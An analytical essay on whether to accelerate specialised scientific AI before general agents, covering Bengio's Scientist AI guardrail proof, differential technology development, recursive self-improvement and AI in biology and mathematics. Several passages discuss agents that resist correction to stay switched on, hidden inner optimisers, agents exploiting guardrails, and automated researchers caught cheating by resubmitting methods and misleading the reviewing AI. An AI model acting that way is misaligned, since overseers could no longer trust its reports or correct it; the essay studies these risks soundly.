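For *R*, the argument is that serious harm requires many mistakes in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration. Independence is doubtful, because a network that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation may miss it in all 10,000 replies. They concede in an appendix that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss barely changes.

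In a 2026 interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio asked what evil could come from a randomly initialised network. Very little could, but *R* compares networks with the same loss, so late in training the relevant random networks are the ones that already predict well. Ordinary sampling would almost never find such a network, and it is much less obvious that one would be harmless.

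The argument for *C* is that no training signal favours the dangerous networks, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. The table shows how much of the case is proved.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, on the assumption that training multiplies the dangerous share by no more than *C* |
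| *C* and *R* are small | Informal argument, with a partial mathematical treatment that adds further assumptions |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the ideal posterior | Assumption |
| Factual questions keep their intended meaning in fields with few verified facts | Assumption, which experiments could test |
| With ideal probabilities, the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable | Assumption, which developers must check for each use |

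The guardrail assumption matters because the small risks from many answers can add up to a large one, even when each answer passes the check. The analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may not be true in an emergency ward.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only harm from hidden goals in the Predictor. It leaves out human misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, attacks with specially written questions, and interactions between several Predictors. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, so a Predictor that misses a hazard still counts as safe if the data contain no sign of that hazard. The paper gives only a list of requirements for the software that would rewrite the training data.

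LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, states these limits fairly but adds that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor's training, but in use, a stricter guardrail withholds more answers, including some that would have been useful.

### What LawZero has done, and the plan for an agent

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*). In *Introducing LawZero*, he explained that he was responding to evidence of deception, hacking and self-preservation in frontier models, and that he wanted an organisation that put safety ahead of commercial pressures. It began with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*, an article on the website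 of the software company Weights & Biases. Its backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The 2026 paper lists LawZero as an affiliation for ten of its 16 authors, and its acknowledgments name further supporters, including the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving.

The 2026 paper is theoretical and proposes experiments, but it reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked whether LawZero could soon train a "scrappy" first version, and Bengio said that this was exactly the plan. He added that the mathematics would probably not apply to it, because it would not meet all the conditions. One condition is that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, since it might inherit human drives, but fine-tuning existing models is one of the cheap demonstrations Bengio has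 in mind. The first results may therefore show whether the method makes models more honest, but they will not test the full guarantee.

Bengio said in the interview that he had put too much emphasis on the system's lack of agency, when the world is demanding agents. After the guardrail, the next step in his programme is an agent built from the same Predictor. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and choose on that basis. He believes the mathematics can be extended to give this agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 paper does not include that extension, and LawZero describes agents as current research.

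An agent has a reason to look for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, and every neural network makes mistakes. Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because a determined opponent will always find a way past an imperfect guardrail. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together in one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unsure. That could work for LawZero's own agent, but it isn't an option for a guardrail added to another company's agent, which is the use he expects first. Such a guardrail would have to detect when its own estimates are unreliable and refuse to approve the action.

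He has also given different accounts of how capable a guardrail must be. The 2025 paper says it must be at least as capable as the system it guards. In the interview he suggested that it could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but warned that a smart agent might defeat a simpler monitor. The two accounts are compatible if a smaller specialist can match a larger agent at judging harm, which LawZero would have to demonstrate.

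Building only the Predictor would delay agents, which suits someone who wants science to come first. The planned Scientist AI agent, if it succeeded, would be another general agent, though perhaps a more honest one. The case for building it would therefore depend on its safety rather than on science coming before general agents.

### Objections and replies

Training might create an agent even if its designers don't intend it. To predict how a schemer will behave, a network has to learn how to scheme, so an accurate Predictor would already contain much of what a schemer needs. Some part of it might then start distorting the answers to pursue its own goal. AI safety researchers call such a part an inner optimiser.

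Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that hidden goals carry a penalty. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe an agenda has a prior about a thousand times smaller, and a network with limited computing power predicts less well if it uses some of that power for a secret plan. The 2026 paper adds that a hidden optimiser would either be detectable in the Explainer's statements or have to distort many safety judgements, which would raise the loss.

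This reply works well if the planner contributes nothing to the predictions. It is weaker if the planner also helps the network predict people, because training would then keep it, and only a small further change might separate modelling a schemer from acting like one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that training could favour dangerous networks by accident, through features such as general capability. They suggest comparing networks with the same loss to see whether anything that guides training also distinguishes the dangerous ones. Finding such a link would undermine the safety case, but the comparison could not confirm that the case is sound.

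A real network also has finite computing power, so it will miss some theories, whereas the ideal posterior is safe partly because it includes every one. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to that of a person with poor sight trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start the search from all the theories human scientists have already proposed, put margins of error around the probabilities, and have the system decline to answer when the margins are wide. The margins help when the network has found a theory and the details are uncertain, but they help less when it has never found the right theory, because it then has no sign that they should be wider.

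The 2026 reply is that the theorem applies at every step of training, so the Predictor does not have to reach the ideal to be safe from hidden goals. This answers only part of the worry, because a Predictor with no goals can still make a disastrous mistake about a new drug, and the theorem does not cover such mistakes.

No one has demonstrated Scientist AI at frontier scale, either. Introducing the interview, Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and fear it will arrive too late because frontier models are advancing fast and are so expensive to match. Bengio answers that Scientist AI can use the same kinds of network, raw text and basic training method as today's models, and that only the objective and the presentation of the data would change. He therefore expects training to cost a similar amount. The 2026 paper argues that the new format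 loses none of the information a language model uses, but it treats equal performance as an engineering requirement that developers still have to meet.

Bengio said that the full version, an agent, would need about as much computing power as the best current models. He said his "little nonprofit", LawZero, cannot pay for that, so companies, governments or philanthropists would have to. To persuade them, he wants to show on smaller models that the new training makes a system more honest than an ordinary model of the same size, without making it less capable.

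## Why might science first be safer, and when would it backfire?

Putting science first would be safer if it sped up protective research more than it sped up general AI. Supporters make three arguments for it. Specialised systems lack the combination of properties that could let an AI escape human control. Their discoveries can strengthen society's defences and improve methods for making AI safe before general agents exist. Early cures and other benefits would also give people less reason to rush to build general agents. The plan would backfire most easily by speeding up AI research, which is also a science and could produce general agents before the protections are ready.

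### Fewer dangerous agents in the meantime

The fear of losing control comes from how agents acquire and pursue goals, and Bengio and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. A developer may specify a goal badly, because nobody can list every case in which an action would be unacceptable. A capable agent may then follow the wording of the goal but defeat its purpose. Even if the developer specifies the goal well, the agent may learn a slightly different one that produces the same behaviour in training and tests but different behaviour afterwards. An agent that learns from rewards may also take control of the mechanism that delivers them. In all these cases, staying switched on and gaining resources would help the agent achieve almost any goal, so it has a reason to resist correction.

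None of this applies to AlphaFold, which returns a protein structure and stops. Planning to stay switched on would not make its next prediction more accurate.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how likely a catastrophe is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should assess a risk carefully before taking it if the possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence above 10%.

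This is an argument for specialised systems over general agents, and it has little to do with which comes first. AlphaFold would be just as safe if it had arrived after general agents. Building specialised systems first reduces risk only while people use them instead of agents. Once agents arrive, any lasting benefit depends on what people gained from the delay.

### Protections before dangers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general way to use such a wait, which he called differential technological development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that nobody can reliably ban a feasible and profitable technology, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and sometimes which comes first. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he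 wanted vaccines, protective gear and sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

In the same paper, Bostrom applied this principle to AI and, contrary to today's supporters of science first, concluded that superintelligence should come early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could then help them with other dangers, for instance by shortening the period in which self-replicating nanomachines existed without a defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

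His reasoning implies that, of two technologies, the one that does more to make the other safe should come first. A reliable way to check what an AI has learned would help make general agents safer, but a new cancer drug would not. Putting science first is therefore a safety strategy only to the extent that the research makes general agents safer.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends the idea to research funders, regulators and companies. Its example is climate change, where advancing low-emission technologies reduces the harm from older ones. The paper favours three kinds of technology: defensive technologies, which protect people from a harm; safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at less risk. For AI, a system that detects new pandemic viruses would be defensive,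 a training method that stops models from deceiving people would be a safety technology, and Scientist AI would be a substitute for general agents.

The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Hassabis's wrong forecast about language shows how easily such predictions can fail in AI.

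*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research group Forethought, applies the idea to uses of AI. It proposes speeding up tools that help people foresee problems (such as AI forecasters), tools that help them cooperate (such as systems for verifying treaties), and tools that address particular dangers. The last group includes automated AI safety research, which might help safety methods keep up with increasingly complex systems if it comes early enough relative to automated research on AI capabilities.

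Forethought thinks that people may be able to bring obviously profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years, but it does not expect gains of decades. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. To gain that time, funders can collect specialised data, build performance tests, and persuade companies to reserve computing power for the work.

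In its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought explains why it prefers speeding up helpful tools to slowing down dangerous ones. Anyone can build a helpful tool without permission, and almost everyone will welcome it. If one developer gives up a dangerous project, another may take it over. Forethought still thinks some people should work on slowing dangerous developments. It also acknowledges that a speed-up may not last, because the market might have built the same tool soon afterwards or later AI might make it easy to reproduce.

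Forethought argues for protective research, but a funder could follow all of its advice without delaying general agents. The tools it recommends could run on general models, and it expects broad AI progress to drive many of them.

### Less reason to rush

Early benefits might also reduce the pressure to build general agents quickly. One reason to want them soon is that people are dying of diseases that AI might cure, and that reason weakens with each disease that specialised systems cure. Bostrom's case for early superintelligence would also weaken if narrow tools made pandemics and other disasters less likely, because people would have less need of a superintelligence to prevent them.

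The argument that scientific benefits would reduce the rush to general AI is the weakest of the three. The benefits would have to come early, and new drugs like those from Isomorphic Labs take years to reach patients. Success could even increase the rush. Forethought notes that a new AI application can add to the hype and attract investment, which would bring general AI closer, although it can also draw talented people away from other areas of AI. A company racing for the revenue from replacing workers, or because it fears a rival, would probably keep racing even if specialised systems had cured cancer.

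### How much earlier could general AI arrive?

If speeding up science also makes general AI arrive sooner, the extra protection has to outweigh the lost time. Forethought suggests comparing the benefit of having a tool earlier with the benefit of the extra time people would have without pursuing it. A simple formula shows what this comparison depends on.

Suppose general AI is *T* years away if nobody steers. Steering multiplies the pace of protective research by *m* and moves the arrival of general AI to *T′* years from now. Measured in years of work at today's pace, people would complete *T* years of protective research without steering and *m* × *T′* years with it. Steering helps only if

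*m* × *T′* > *T*.

In the table, general AI is six years away (*T* = 6) and steering doubles the pace of protective research (*m* = 2).

| General AI arrives in | Protective research by then, in years of work at today's pace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years, without steering | 6 | Baseline |
| 4 years | 8 | Gain |
| 3 years | 6 | Break-even |
| 2 years | 4 | Loss |

The real condition is probably stricter, because the formula assumes that the pace of research doubles at once. If the doubling came only after two years and general AI arrived in four, people would get two years of research at the old pace and two at the new one. That equals six years of research at the old pace, so the gain would vanish.

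The formula also assumes that AI can speed up all protective work, but AI may not speed up passing laws or training inspectors much. If AI doubled the pace of only half the work, the average pace would rise by half, and four years would again be worth six. With both problems together, four years would be worth only five, which is a loss.

Steering that delays general AI makes *T′* greater than *T*, so it meets the condition even if protective research goes no faster than before. A successful ban on general agents can therefore improve safety without any scientific breakthrough, whereas a funding programme that brings general AI closer does so only if the protective research goes well.

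### Misuse of biological design tools

Science first could also backfire without bringing general AI any closer. A biological design tool is an AI model that proposes new proteins, molecules or genetic sequences. A narrow one with no goals poses little risk of escaping human control, but a person could use it to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Bostrom considered a technology neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, so speeding up such a tool might make nobody safer. The danger depends largely on who has access. Keep the Future Human proposes restricting the public release of powerful systems, much as governments restrict details of nuclear and explosive technology. Fewer researchers could then use the tools, which would reduce the scientific benefit. A funder could reduce the danger by paying for defences first, such as the screening systems Forethought suggests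 to stop people from synthesising pandemic viruses.

### When the science is AI research

AI research can produce both better safety methods and better general agents, so it affects both *m* and *T′*. Suppose AI speeds up progress towards general AI by a factor of *c*, so that *T′* = *T*/*c*. The break-even condition then becomes *m* > *c*, which means protective research has to speed up by more than progress towards general AI does.

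AI companies already use AI in their own research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). It hopes to have a fuller "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

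eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the present arrangement as people deciding what to do while several agents work on separate pieces. It cautions that OpenAI's figures show how much work the company hands to agents, and not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried about where this leads. As Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki published a warning at the same time, asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

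The amount of work agents do is a poor guide to how much they speed up research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the speed-up and ask whether AI progress has become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep getting faster even if companies added no more researchers or computing power.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, the algorithms researchers already have make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

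*a* + (*b* × *d*) > 1,

where *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of new improvements, *b* is their effect on AI capability, and *d* is the effect of AI capability on the pace of improvements. As an invented example, let *a* and *b* both be 0.5. If *d* is 0.8, the total is 0.9, and growth gradually slows unless companies add more people or computers. If *d* rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1, and progress keeps accelerating.

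They compare this condition with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of overall AI capability. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore not yet self-sustaining, but they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they would like companies to publish information such as how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces.

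Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* focuses more on what the loop could become. It finds that the loop could overcome the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find. Costly experiments and training runs that take months could slow the loop down, but Forethought thinks there may be ways around both. This is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the loop so far.

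Science first can backfire well before the loop becomes self-sustaining. Companies keep adding computing power, and AI that makes their researchers more productive helps them use it. General AI could then arrive while progress would still slow without continued investment.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possibility that would strengthen the case for science first. AI might become much better at narrow tasks, such as optimising the benchmarks used in AI research, without improving much at the broad range of economically important work. Research automation could then look dramatic inside AI companies while general agents remained years away.

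### Could AI research be left out?

An obvious remedy is to exclude AI research from the sciences to accelerate. Developers and governments already treat AI that improves AI as a separate risk. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose safety policies cover it. British and American government bodies also test models for related abilities.

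Leaving out AI research is easy for narrow systems. AlphaFold cannot invent a training method, and a funder who pays only for protein models probably speeds up AI research very little. A general model is much harder to restrict, because writing code, analysing data and designing experiments are as useful in an AI company as in a biology laboratory. The developer could forbid AI research, but the model would still be able to do it. Drexler observes that AI research divides into many separate tasks, which makes a ban even harder to enforce, because a tool that designs chips or speeds up code doesn't look like an AI researcher.

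Progress in other sciences can speed up AI indirectly. Forethought warns that automating research in one area may make it easier to automate research in another. Hassabis's plan included energy and materials, and Cunningham and colleagues name power supply as one possible limit on the growth of computing. Cheap electricity or better materials for chips would ease that limit. These effects would probably take years to reach data centres, so they matter most if general AI is still far off.

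Excluding AI research completely would also rule out automated safety research. A more useful rule would depend on the purpose of the work. For example, developers could use AI to find and correct deception in models, but not to make models more capable. Somebody would have to check that developers followed the rule, because both kinds of work involve proposing a training method, running it and measuring the result.

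### General agents as safety researchers

General agents can already do some of this safety research, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen and colleagues, two of whom list Anthropic as an affiliation, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's general models. They chose ten well-known alignment failures, or ways an AI can fail to behave as people intend, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

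Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and wrote a short paper proposing a training method before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its score on a shared leaderboard and tried again.

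Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed on each benchmark. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives a score of 20%, and failing to improve on even one gives zero. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

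For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods after each result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, and giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

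In a further test, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch index. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. The test covered only the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

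These results count against the claim that speeding up safety research requires specialised systems. General agents read the literature, wrote the code and chose their own directions, and nobody had to build a separate tool for each failure. Holding back general agents would therefore also slow this kind of safety research, which lowers *m*.

The results apply only to failures that people can already measure. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when an AI works alone for days, so each experiment on them would be slow. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the formula, *m* would then be smaller than *c*, and automating AI research as a whole would leave people less protected.

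People must also be able to trust the automated researchers. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in a few they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. Hidden benchmarks and code checks make cheating harder on tasks like these, but a dishonest or mistaken answer could go unnoticed on questions where people must judge the work themselves.

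Such questions are the best reason to want a system without goals of its own, such as Scientist AI, but nobody yet knows whether it would do this research better than existing agents.

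## Can specialised systems do the research without general ones?

Specialised systems can do important parts of scientific research without a general model, but they do best where people have already collected the right data and agreed what a correct answer looks like, as in predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather. In mathematics, general models overtook specialised ones between 2024 and 2025. In medicine, American regulators have not yet fully approved a drug discovered by AI. Slow trials and missing data cause much of that delay, and would hold back a general model too.

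### What made AlphaFold possible

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, estimated that experimenters had worked out the shapes of around 100,000 proteins, out of billions whose sequences were known.

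AlphaFold depended on those solved structures, which researchers had deposited over decades in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Jumper and colleagues trained their network on the archive, then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences. They kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and trained a new network on these together with the archive. The extra round improved accuracy considerably, although training on the archive alone had already given good results.

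The design also builds in a lot of knowledge about proteins:

1. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably sit close together in the folded protein.
2. The network keeps one table of the related sequences and another of every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It updates the pairs in triangles, because the distances between any three points have to fit together geometrically.
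3. A final stage places each piece of the chain in space.
4. The network runs the result through the same steps again to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

A blind contest held every two years tested AlphaFold on protein structures that experimenters had solved but not yet made public. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry.

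The AI news site Transformer describes protein structure as one of biology's most tractable problems. DeepMind had a huge, clean dataset and knew exactly what kind of answer it wanted, and scientists already had ways to check it. Other medical problems share these features. In *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a Center for Humane Technology interview about her work, the physician Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute gives the examples of finding breast cancer on scans and predicting whether a new molecule is toxic. The table compares them with the much harder problem of curing cancer.

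| Problem | What the answer looks like | Data to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | A three-dimensional shape | About 100,000 solved structures |
| Breast cancer on a scan | Cancer or no cancer | Many scans that radiologists have labelled |
| Toxicity of a new molecule | Harmful or safe | Libraries of compounds with known effects in people |
| A cure for cancer | Anything from a small molecule to a living cell therapy | No comparable archive |

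A specialised system suits the research in the top three rows because someone has already decided what to predict. In the last row, much of the research is working out what to predict.

### From structures to drugs

AlphaFold has clearly helped biologists. Decades of experiments had determined structures for only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins when Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) used the system to predict the structures of nearly all human proteins, in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold*, a review of the system's first five years, that more than 200,000 papers have used some part of it in their methods. An independent analysis they cite, by the Innovation Growth Lab, suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more new experimental structures. So the predictions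 seem to have led to more laboratory work, often on unfamiliar proteins.

New drugs have arrived much more slowly. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether it counts as AI-discovered is contested because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Dubach notes in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that another candidate, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, had positive results in a mid-stage trial in 2025.

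Isomorphic Labs has made less clinical progress. It aims to start trials by the end of 2026, a year later than Hassabis had promised, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but The Pharma Letter's profile *Isomorphic Labs* reports that no patient or volunteer had yet received one of the company's molecules. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion in November, it was still preparing for its first trials.

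The trials themselves explain part of the wait. The FDA's figures, which the tracker reproduces, show how many drugs pass each phase.

| Phase | Question | Usual length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

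Multiplying the shares shows that about 6% of drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but that work comes before Phase 1. They cannot tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

### How general models took the lead in mathematics

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, the leading AI entries were specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

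A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a general reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers.

The problems differed between the two years, so the scores are not a controlled comparison. The specialised and general systems also had more in common than those labels suggest. AlphaProof was built around a pre-trained language model, and Google gave its 2025 model extra worked solutions to mathematics problems. Even so, in 2025 developers no longer needed a separate program for geometry or a person to translate each question.

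General models then improved quickly on research-level problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated. Epoch had corrected and shortened the set between those dates, but that could explain only a small part of the rise.

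In October 2026 OpenAI went beyond benchmarks and published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, mathematicians must still judge whether the formal statement means what the paper claims and whether the result matters. Because the model is unreleased, outsiders cannot test how well it does at anything besides mathematics.

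General models have outperformed specialised systems in mathematics, even though mathematics, like protein structure, has a clear target and a checkable answer. The likely reason is that mathematicians write their work down in language, which general models already learn from, and a computer can generate and check endless practice problems without a laboratory. New measurements of proteins, however, require experiments. If this explanation is right, specialised systems should keep their advantage longest in fields where the evidence consists of measurements.

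### Weather and biology

Weather forecasting is such a field. GenCast, another Google DeepMind system, learned from about 40 years of weather data. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) found in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* that GenCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre put its own specialised AI model into regular service in February 2025.

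These results show that forecasters can get large gains without a general model. The comparison was with physics-based forecasting, so it does not establish that a general model would do worse.

Comparisons in drug design have a similar limitation. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. The company ran the test itself, and The Pharma Letter notes that nobody has independently replicated the results. Both systems are specialised, so the test shows that such systems are still improving but does not compare them with a language model.

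The large laboratories are meanwhile selling biologists products that are better described as general models adapted for science than as successors to AlphaFold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's Claude Science, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, Microsoft's Quine and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist all work like large language models but also draw on scientific datasets such as DNA sequences.

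In the interview, Javorsky credits today's useful medical work to scientists who build custom models on carefully curated data, and says that small companies and universities developed her examples. A large company can build such models too. DeepMind built AlphaFold and has since added AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, which assess genetic mutations, and AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to chosen targets.

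### The disputed enzyme discovery

In spring 2026 Anthropic formed a biology group to see whether general models, rather than specialised ones, could speed up discoveries that start with somebody noticing something odd in nature. The group's first prominent result came in September, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an unusual repeating pattern in DNA.

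Scripps News reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, about 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report, which the biologists followed up in the laboratory. The system comes from viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

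Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system. He had used Claude extensively and uploaded analyses and drafts of his dissertation to his private account. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

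Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his findings and says he cannot prove that it did. He suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on information related to his work, or that its scientists may have guided the search more than the announcement implied. He now finds the second explanation more plausible.

If information from Mestre's work reached Claude, the result is weak evidence on whether a general model can discover things. If Anthropic's experts gave more guidance, the result shows that such a model can help specialists search, which is still useful. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, leans towards the second reading. He points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and thinks AI is good at searching for a needle in a haystack when experts direct it. If Claude found the system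 independently, the overlap with Mestre's work would count in Claude's favour, because a human expert had judged the same pattern worth studying.

The scientific value is uncertain. Anthropic has not worked out what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the research. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, calls the results interesting but preliminary and notes that they do not demonstrate gene editing.

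Claude did one step of the search that AlphaFold could not have done. It received a vague instruction and had to decide which of thousands of enzymes looked interesting. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considers this a real change from asking an AI to analyse a particular dataset, but he adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### Where general agents fall short

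Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested that later work more directly, in machine learning. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent got six days, internet access, additional computing power and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could not look up the papers' findings because they were not online. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

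The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, but rated their originality higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of their model budget and finished with hours to spare. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the study.

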